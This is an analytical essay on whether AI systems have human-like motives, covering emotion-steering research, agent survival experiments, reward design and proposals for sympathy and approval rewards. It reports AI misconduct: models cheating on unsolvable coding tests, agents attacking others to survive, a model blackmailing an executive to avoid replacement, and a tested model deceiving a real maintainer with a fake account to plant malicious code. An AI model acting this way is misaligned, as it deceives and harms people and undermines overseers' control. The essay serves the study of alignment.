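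Similar concepts don't guarantee similar reasoning. Language models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry", although they could solve much harder problems. One Claude model calculated that 3 + 5 = 8, contradicted this in its answer and then produced an apology. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a novelist's mistake about the boiling point of water, which a clever character in the novel then repeats. On this view, the character may be human-like even though the system that writes it has unusual gaps. This may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports their theory and strange behaviour only shows that the model is a poor author, few observations could count against the theory.

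### Emotion concepts without a body

A system could reason like a person and still lack anything like a person's shifting moods and needs. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something like these in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each one. They found a characteristic pattern for each word by averaging the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracting the average for all the emotions.

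The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message hardly changed. The patterns were also structured like human emotions. The largest difference between them had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second-largest had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple analysis of the words might give a similar result.

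Their experiments on preferences are more informative. They gave the model every pairing of 64 activities, asked which it preferred, and ranked the activities with the Elo system from chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then used a technique called steering, which added an emotion pattern to the model's internal activations while it read about an activity. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile". The patterns therefore affect what the model chooses as well as how it describes feelings.

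These emotion patterns also affect whether the model cheats. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and faded once a dishonest solution had passed the tests. The model cheated more often when steered towards desperation and less often when steered towards calm. When steered towards desperation, it sometimes cheated even though its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

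This rise and fall resembles a drive in Hull's theory, which builds up until something relieves it. But hunger grows because the body is running out of fuel, whereas the emotion patterns mostly reflect whatever is relevant to the current or next piece of text. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the characters' feelings. The researchers found no lasting state in the model's activity that corresponded to the assistant's mood, though the model can recover the mood from earlier text.

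The patterns come from pretraining, and later training changes how often they appear. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training strengthened the patterns for "broody" and "reflective" and weakened the one for "enthusiastic". Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also have concepts of hunger and tiredness, but models seldom use these when they play an assistant. The same pretraining could therefore support a hungry character or a patient one, depending on which the developers reward.

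The findings show that one internal pattern can affect the model's choices in many different situations, as a mood does in people, but they don't show that the model feels anything. In this respect, the model's motives are organised partly like a human's, although no bodily need controls their organisation.

### Agents that fight or share to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a simulated grid where they could run out of energy and die. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding food added 50. The researchers told the agents that they would die without energy and that they could share energy or kill one another for it, but didn't tell them to survive.

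In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure and warned it that the path crossed deadly poison.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed and entered the poison |
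|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models absorbed real survival instincts from human writing. They suggest that people's accounts of decisions contain many rules for staying alive, and that a model trained to predict these accounts learns the rules as part of sensible behaviour.

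The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. If each model had a single drive to survive, the models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, yet it usually refused to enter the poison. An agent might also have avoided the poison because dying would stop it from collecting treasure.

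The effect of the game is also hard to explain with a drive. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Hunger would not lessen in a starving animal because it was told it was in a game. The fall fits a model that predicts what a character would do at least as well as it fits the researchers' interpretation, which is that the earlier attacks came from a real instinct. Characters in survival stories often fight over the last food, while players in a friendly game may not.

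The percentages in these tests fit just six trials for each model, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. The instructions may also have contributed, since they mentioned killing and death and asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". More trials that varied the story but kept energy levels the same would show whether an agent's behaviour depends on its shortage of energy or on the kind of story it seems to be in.

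### When stated and enacted values differ

Human writing also contains goals such as honesty and the safety of others, and models can explain these goals well. But an accident in July 2026 suggests that being able to explain them may not be enough to make a model act on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cyberattack skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safety filters off. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real public software project.

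The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's account of what the agent did to get the code accepted. The agent created an account and tried to persuade the project's maintainer, then created a second account that posed as another human user and supported the change. It also sent targeted emails with malicious content. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

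If the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it may have treated the second account as a move in a game. If it knew a real person was reading its messages, it put solving the exercise ahead of honesty.

People fail to live up to their values too. A man can sincerely condemn lying and still lie about his age on a dating site, but he usually has a competing wish that explains the lie, and he may feel ashamed later. Byrnes's acquaintances who could explain what honour requires but didn't care about it may be a closer comparison.

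Another explanation is that the model may adopt different personas, acting as a thoughtful adviser when asked whether an attack is wrong and as a determined hacker during a hacking exercise. If so, it should give a less scrupulous answer about the ethics of the attack when asked in the middle of the exercise than when asked beforehand. If it still calls the attack harmful and then carries on, it has the right concept but little motive to act on it. Either result would mean that a model's answers to questions about values, asked outside the task, are a poor guide to what it will do.

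### Whether the likeness will last

Byrnes thinks models get much of their decency from imitating people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that people behave well largely because of approval reward. By imitating people, models learn some of the same behaviour without the reward that produced it. For instance, a model may apologise for a mistake much as a person who wanted to be liked would.

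Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI, and he expects other kinds of AI to lack approval reward unless programmers put it in.

Marks and colleagues describe the range of opinion with two images. In one, the model is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has strange goals of its own and wears the friendly assistant as a mask. In the other, the model is like a computer's operating system and the assistant is like a program running on it. The operating system has no goals, so the only goals to worry about are the assistant's.

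Reward training can create goal-directed behaviour without any human example, as it does in programs that teach themselves chess. As developers use more of it, models may depend less on the characters they learned from text. Small models trained on hard chess puzzles, for example, seem to have gained new abilities. But a model that can already imitate thousands of people has a simple way to earn reward by adjusting one of those characters. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They judge informally that the idea of personas still predicted models' behaviour as well as before, after developers greatly increased reward training during 2025.

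One of their experiments suggests that later training changes more than what the assistant says. A user's message said that a coin toss would decide whether the user asked about dice or asked for help poisoning a city's water. The researchers stopped the text just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads", which meant the dice question, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before its later training, the model typically treated the two results in such tests as about equally likely. An assistant inside the story could not control the user's coin, so the assistant's preferences had affected the rest of the story as well.

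The experiments on o3 are the best evidence that reward training weakens some good behaviour, since the late version usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader wanted it to. But this doesn't show that the model had become less human-like, because many people also break promises to get good marks. More reward training may replace one human pattern with another before it produces anything unlike human behaviour.

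### Whether safe motives must be human-like

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives, and they think a superhuman AI with such drives would destroy nearly everything people value. Joe Carlsmith disputed this in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He accepts that AI systems may well have alien motives, but he does not think this settles whether the systems are safe.

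Like Pope, he points out that a language model has concepts such as honesty before anyone rewards it, so later training can use them. He admits that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. He also thinks people who count each case of bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should count the many cases of good behaviour as evidence against that.

His main argument is that an AI's values need to be exactly right only if it is going to reshape the world to suit them. An AI that valued something slightly different from human happiness, and had unlimited power to bring it about, might create a world that no person would want. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as deceive its users or resist being switched off. Such an AI could be safe even if its reasons for refusing were peculiar, just as an accountant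 with peculiar reasons for not stealing is still safe to employ.

Carlsmith compares an AI with odd motives to image-recognition software. The software makes mistakes that no person would make, and someone who tries to fool it can usually succeed. It is still reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those in its training. Similarly, the AI needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

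However, an AI that also has long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its rules happen not to forbid. An accountant who will not steal but badly wants to be rich might find a legal way to ruin her clients. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives. If developers have to do so at first, he wants them to move on quickly.

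Human-like motives would not remove the danger either. In the emotion research, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail, as a frightened person in its position might, in 22 per cent of the tests, and did so more often when the researchers strengthened its "desperate" pattern.

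## Building machines with drives like ours

A language model that resorts to blackmail has read about frightened people, whose behaviour it could copy. A machine that learned mainly from reward would have less human behaviour to copy, so its motives would depend more on what its designers chose to reward. Silver and Sutton propose such machines in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver has since started Ineffable Intelligence, which had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

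### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people is unlikely to take a machine far beyond what people know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through trial and error. They want agents to learn over months or years, as animals do, from rewards that measure results. To judge a cake recipe, for example, they would rather have someone eat the cake and say how it tasted. At present, an expert might grade the recipe just by reading it, and may mark down a good one that looks wrong on paper.

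The world offers plenty of such signals, including heart rate, exam results, profit and pain. Any one of them alone would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines signals to suit the user. If a woman wants to get fitter, the network might reward her assistant based on her sleep and daily steps. The network would then adjust the mix according to how satisfied she was, while the assistant learned to get more reward.

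Byrnes also expects powerful AI to learn in roughly this way, but he thinks this plan for controlling it would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he points out that the assistant could earn more by attaching the woman's step tracker to a paint shaker, or by drugging her so that she slept longer. Adjusting the mixture may not help. Suppose the assistant at first earns 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep. The woman notices the false steps and complains, so the system stops counting steps.

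| What the assistant does | Steps recorded | Hours asleep | Points at first | Points after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches her normally | 9,000 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| Uses the paint shaker | 60,000 | 8 | 68 | 8 |
| Drugs her | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The complaint removes the reason to use the paint shaker, but drugging her now earns the most reward. Byrnes compares the possible mixtures to a snake pit, because a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help if they are all dangerous. Rewarding the assistant directly for her satisfaction has the same problem, because the assistant could threaten her until she said she was satisfied.

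Engineers would surely notice a paint shaker and change the reward. Byrnes expects such fixes to work for years and make companies a lot of money. He thinks they will fail once an AI can foresee them and plan around them, for example by hiding what it is doing. An AI rewarded only for the next hour would have less reason to scheme, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

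Byrnes's examples are persuasive, but they don't prove that every possible mixture is dangerous. They also depend on the assistant aiming at roughly what the reward scores. Turner argues that a trained system may instead come to want something that merely accompanied the reward. Byrnes accepts that a badly written reward and a badly learned goal could cancel each other out, but he sees no reason to expect this. Silver has said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research.

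### Which drives a machine would need

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides innate drives into those that any general intelligence may need, those that are merely human, and those that no animal has.

| Drives | Examples | Would a machine have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, hunger, disgust, awe | Only if developers work out how to build them and choose to |
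| Drives found in no animal | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, unless developers avoid them |

Byrnes thinks a machine may need innate curiosity only early in training, when it knows nothing and needs some reason to explore. Later, an AI trying to invent a solar cell would look for information even without innate curiosity, because experience would have taught it that information helps. He doubts that curiosity would be enough even early on, because a curious machine might spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborn babies attend to faces and voices, and a machine may need a similar drive to attend to people.

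Byrnes had acquaintances who felt little guilt, and he infers from them that intelligence doesn't require ordinary social drives. A developer who wants an AI to make money will therefore probably leave those drives out and reward the AI when a bank balance rises. This will work well until the AI is able to raise the balance by hacking the bank. Rewards like this are easy to write, but nobody yet knows how to write one for kindness, so Byrnes thinks machines will have alien motives by default.

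Byrnes argues that watching people would not be enough to make a machine kind. An agent that learned from reward could understand every human custom and have no wish to follow any of them. In Byrnes's example, watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream teaches you that the queue leads to ice cream, but this gives you a reason to join it only if you like ice cream. People also tend to copy those they admire, which Byrnes attributes to innate social rewards. Language models copy people without such rewards, but only because of pretraining.

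This is partly a prediction about what developers will do, and they may have more reason to want kind machines than Byrnes expects. Companies already train language models on people's approval, but a model can get approval by only seeming kind. So this training doesn't show that companies know how to write the reward Byrnes has in mind.

### Evolved rewards and artificial curiosity

Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that people still write most rewards by hand, and warns that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if people must write a new one for each environment. Researchers have long tried to find rewards automatically, as evolution did.

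In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and never changed during its life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned from those ratings. The ratings evolved instead of being set by the researchers, because creatures that survived and reproduced passed on their rating networks with random changes. Populations that could both evolve and learn were more successful than those that could do only one.

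In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched for the reward that would lead an agent to score highest on a separate measure of fitness. One of their agents had simulated hunger and thirst and lived on a grid with food and water in different places. Its fitness depended only on how often it was fed, but it could not eat while thirsty. A reward that also penalized thirst led to higher fitness than one based only on food.

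In another of their experiments, food came in boxes but appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food arrived. This shows how evolution could have favoured a habit like that of Harlow's monkeys, which opened puzzles that contained no food. But these worlds were tiny, and the researchers had decided what counted as fitness. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do that for a powerful AI.

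Language models can now do some of this searching. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, then revise the ones that worked best. Its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. But people had already chosen the tasks, and GPT-4 only wrote and improved the rewards for them.

Artificial curiosity has also worked, with some odd failures. Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which an agent got stuck on a ladder, is difficult because rewards are rare. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and it scored better than the average human player. A related experiment rewarded agents for surprise and put a television in their maze. The agents could switch it to a random channel, which kept surprising them, so they learned their way through the maze much more slowly.

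Developers can add a similar bonus when they train language models. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers that were surprising by the models' own predictions. The bonus raised the models' scores on a competition test by about 3 points. Such a bonus makes a system explore during training, but the finished system need not be curious, just as Byrnes's solar-cell inventor could lose its innate curiosity and keep working.

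### Empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks machines will share more of our motives than Byrnes expects. Byrnes set out their differences in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. Cannell's case, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, rests on a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). An agent's empowerment is the amount of influence its actions could have on what happens next:

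empowerment = the largest possible value of I(action; later state)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about the action, and the agent may mix its actions in whatever proportions make this number largest. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. From the middle of a room it can reach five squares, which gives about 2.3 bits. From a corner it can reach three, or about 1.6 bits, and in a locked cell it has zero. (The original definition used what the agent senses instead of the state of the world, but then an agent could score highly just by standing in front of a mirror.)

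Cannell reports that agents rewarded only for empowerment move to the middle of rooms, use keys and escape from predators. He argues that curiosity follows from empowerment, because an agent that understands the world can do more with it, and that the desires for money, status and a long life follow from it too. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, love and empathy, which he thinks evolved separately. In a complicated world, useful results come too rarely to teach a machine much, so he expects any capable learner to need curiosity or empowerment as a reward.

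Byrnes objects that people differ in how much they want status and that genes seem to explain part of the difference, which would be surprising if people sought status only because it is useful to everyone. He also points to revenge, which people sometimes pursue even when it ruins everything else they want. Cannell replies that anger is innate and that revenge results when an angry person makes plans.

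They disagree less about machines than about people. Both think a machine could be very capable without anger or empathy, and that a developer could add a reward for a rising bank balance. Cannell's machine would want knowledge and power as we do, which is worrying if it lacks the sympathy that restrains most people. Cannell says that a machine seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous.

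His solution is to reward machines for empowering people. He describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant helped another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wanted. The assistant opened a door for the leader and, when it planned far enough ahead, moved aside to let the leader go down a tunnel to a reward. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel because the leader would have fewer options inside. *Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards* (2024) presents a later method for more complex tasks, which trains an assistant to increase how much a person's actions influence the future.

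The problem with the blocked tunnel may remain however far ahead the assistant plans. A monk gives up most of his options on purpose, and so does a couple who decide to have a child. An assistant that valued only their options might try to stop them. To help them properly, it would have to know which options they cared about, and Cannell hoped to avoid teaching it that.

### Sympathy and approval for machines

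Byrnes would rather start from the rewards that he thinks make people kind. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that someone has already built a powerful, ruthless AI that learns like a brain, and asks what its programmers should put in the reward function. He proposes some version of sympathy reward and approval reward.

A machine with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval reward should restrain it, as Byrnes thinks it restrains people. Byrnes would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain, perhaps by making the machine regard everyone as a friend. But it may be hard to remove one human drive without affecting others. In his theory, people understand others partly by briefly simulating their feelings, so a machine that couldn't feel spite might misread a spiteful person. A sense of fairness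 might also develop from the same reactions as jealousy.

To build these rewards, programmers would first have to solve the symbol grounding problem, but unlike genes, they can look inside a trained network. They could let the machine learn about people from videos, find the patterns that represent human emotions, and connect the reward to those patterns. The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that researchers can find them, at least in a language model. The machine would also need to talk with people who could approve or disapprove of what it did.

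Connecting the reward once may not be enough. Suppose the programmers detect happiness by looking for smiling faces. If they keep using this detector to train the machine, the machine may eventually invent a way to make people smile without making them happy, and learn to value that. If they stop training, the machine's ideas will go on changing, and what it learned earlier may no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes finds both choices unattractive but leans towards continuing to train, since people's values also keep changing as they learn.

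### Whom the machine would care about

A machine with sympathy reward could still fail to care about people, just as most people don't care how bacteria feel. It could also care too widely and spend money on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks people's innate detectors for one another reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria. People respond differently to cases in between, and their responses can change. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines might start to worry about them after reading an essay or making new friends.

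Programmers could give the machine similar detectors for human faces and speech. Byrnes would aim them only at people and rely on people's concern to protect animals. This seems optimistic, because people who are fond of animals still buy meat from factory farms. The machine might also later change whom it sympathizes with. Like the man who crosses the road to avoid a beggar, a machine that found sympathy painful would have a reason to decide that someone didn't count.

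### Whether good behaviour survives great power

People who break rules usually risk being caught by others about as powerful as themselves. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A far more intelligent machine might think of a lie that nobody could detect, and then imagining being caught would not deter it. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them admire it more.

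Byrnes argues against this worry as well as for it. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash the character. Byrnes feels uneasy about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, but annoying someone hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. So he thinks being honest matters most to him, rather than avoiding disapproval. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble while leading Singapore for about 30 years.

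One politician's example and one writer's introspection are weak evidence about a machine that nobody could overrule. Even Lee had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments. Byrnes concludes only that a machine's pride can survive a large imbalance of power if the machine acquires that pride in the right way.

How the machine's pride developed would affect what it took pride in. Byrnes imagines Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. This may be because his friends admire people who know about wine, or because he loves wine, came to admire others who love it, and wanted to be like them. Byrnes thinks it would be risky to try to make a machine honest by having it seek the approval of people who value honesty. Their approval depends on whether the machine seems honest, and seeming honest may be easier to learn than being honest.

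Byrnes would instead give the machine an innate dislike of confusion and hope that this grew into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way. The machine would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studied the dangers of advanced AI and told people what it found. He prefers this plan to every alternative he can think of, but he expects it to fail.

### Whether outcomes crowd out pride

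Pride in its conduct might not restrain a machine that also felt sympathy. Sympathy gives the machine a goal for the future, that people feel good, while pride mostly concerns how it behaves now. Byrnes worries that the machine could pursue that goal by slowly changing what people consider acceptable, so that no single step looked wrong.

Suppose the machine multiplies the happiness it expects from a plan by the strength of its sympathy, then subtracts a penalty for behaviour it would be ashamed of. These numbers are invented:

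| Plan | Happiness | Shame | Sympathy needed to prefer it to ordinary help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people in ordinary ways | 1 | 0 | |
| Drug everyone by force | 100 | 1,000 | Above 10.1 |
| Slowly persuade society to accept the drug | 100 | 5 | Above 0.05 |

With a sympathy strength of 1, slow persuasion scores 95, ordinary help scores 1, and force scores −900. The machine would therefore not drug anyone by force, but its slow persuasion would still leave the population drugged.

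Byrnes answers that a machine clever enough to plan slow persuasion could also see where the plan was heading and be ashamed of all of it. If it gave slow persuasion a shame score of 1,000 as well, ordinary help would win. It might think of its life as a story and want to be proud of the ending as well as of today's chapter. Byrnes also reasons that sympathy would do nothing if it were weak enough and would overwhelm everything else if it were strong enough, so some strength in between should work. This doesn't quite follow, because as sympathy increases, a machine might go straight from neglecting people to manipulating them, with no safe strength in between. Researchers could test whether a safe strength exists in simple agents long before anyone built a powerful one.

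### The same reward in a different life

An exact copy of the human reward function would not guarantee human values, because a learner's values also depend on what happens to it. When Keith Kendrick had goats raise lambs, the lambs came to prefer goats, although they had the innate drives of sheep. A machine that grew up among copies of itself might likewise feel sympathy only for them. But upbringing can't replace innate drives, since chimpanzees raised in human families did not grow up to be like people.

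Cannell doubts this. He expects developers to train machines in simulations with realistic people, and thinks such machines would recognise that real people have minds, as we recognise that animals do. But this recognition may not stop machines from harming people, since a farmer can know that a pig is frightened and still send it to slaughter.

A learner's body also affects what it learns from a reward. A girl who has fallen off a wall knows something about how her friend feels after the same fall. A machine that has never been hurt would have to learn what pain is from people's faces and words, and its sympathy would depend on how well it understood them. A child learns from hunger to rely on the people who feed her, but a machine with its own power supply would not learn this from a copy of the same drive.

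Childhood and society may matter even more for approval. The girl sees the same few dozen people for years and needs them to forgive her. If she charms a friend with lies, she will probably have to face that friend again. A machine might talk to a million strangers a day and meet few of them twice. Even with the same approval reward as the girl, it could learn that flattery works better than loyalty. Even humans who grew up in different times and places have disagreed about something as basic as whether slavery is wrong.

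Researchers could begin to test this by training agents with the same social rewards. Some would have bodies that could be injured and a few companions they depended on, while others would be invulnerable and meet a new stranger every time. They could then give each agent a chance to cheat someone who would never find out. If only the agents with lasting companions stayed honest, programmers would have to design a machine's early experiences as carefully as its rewards.
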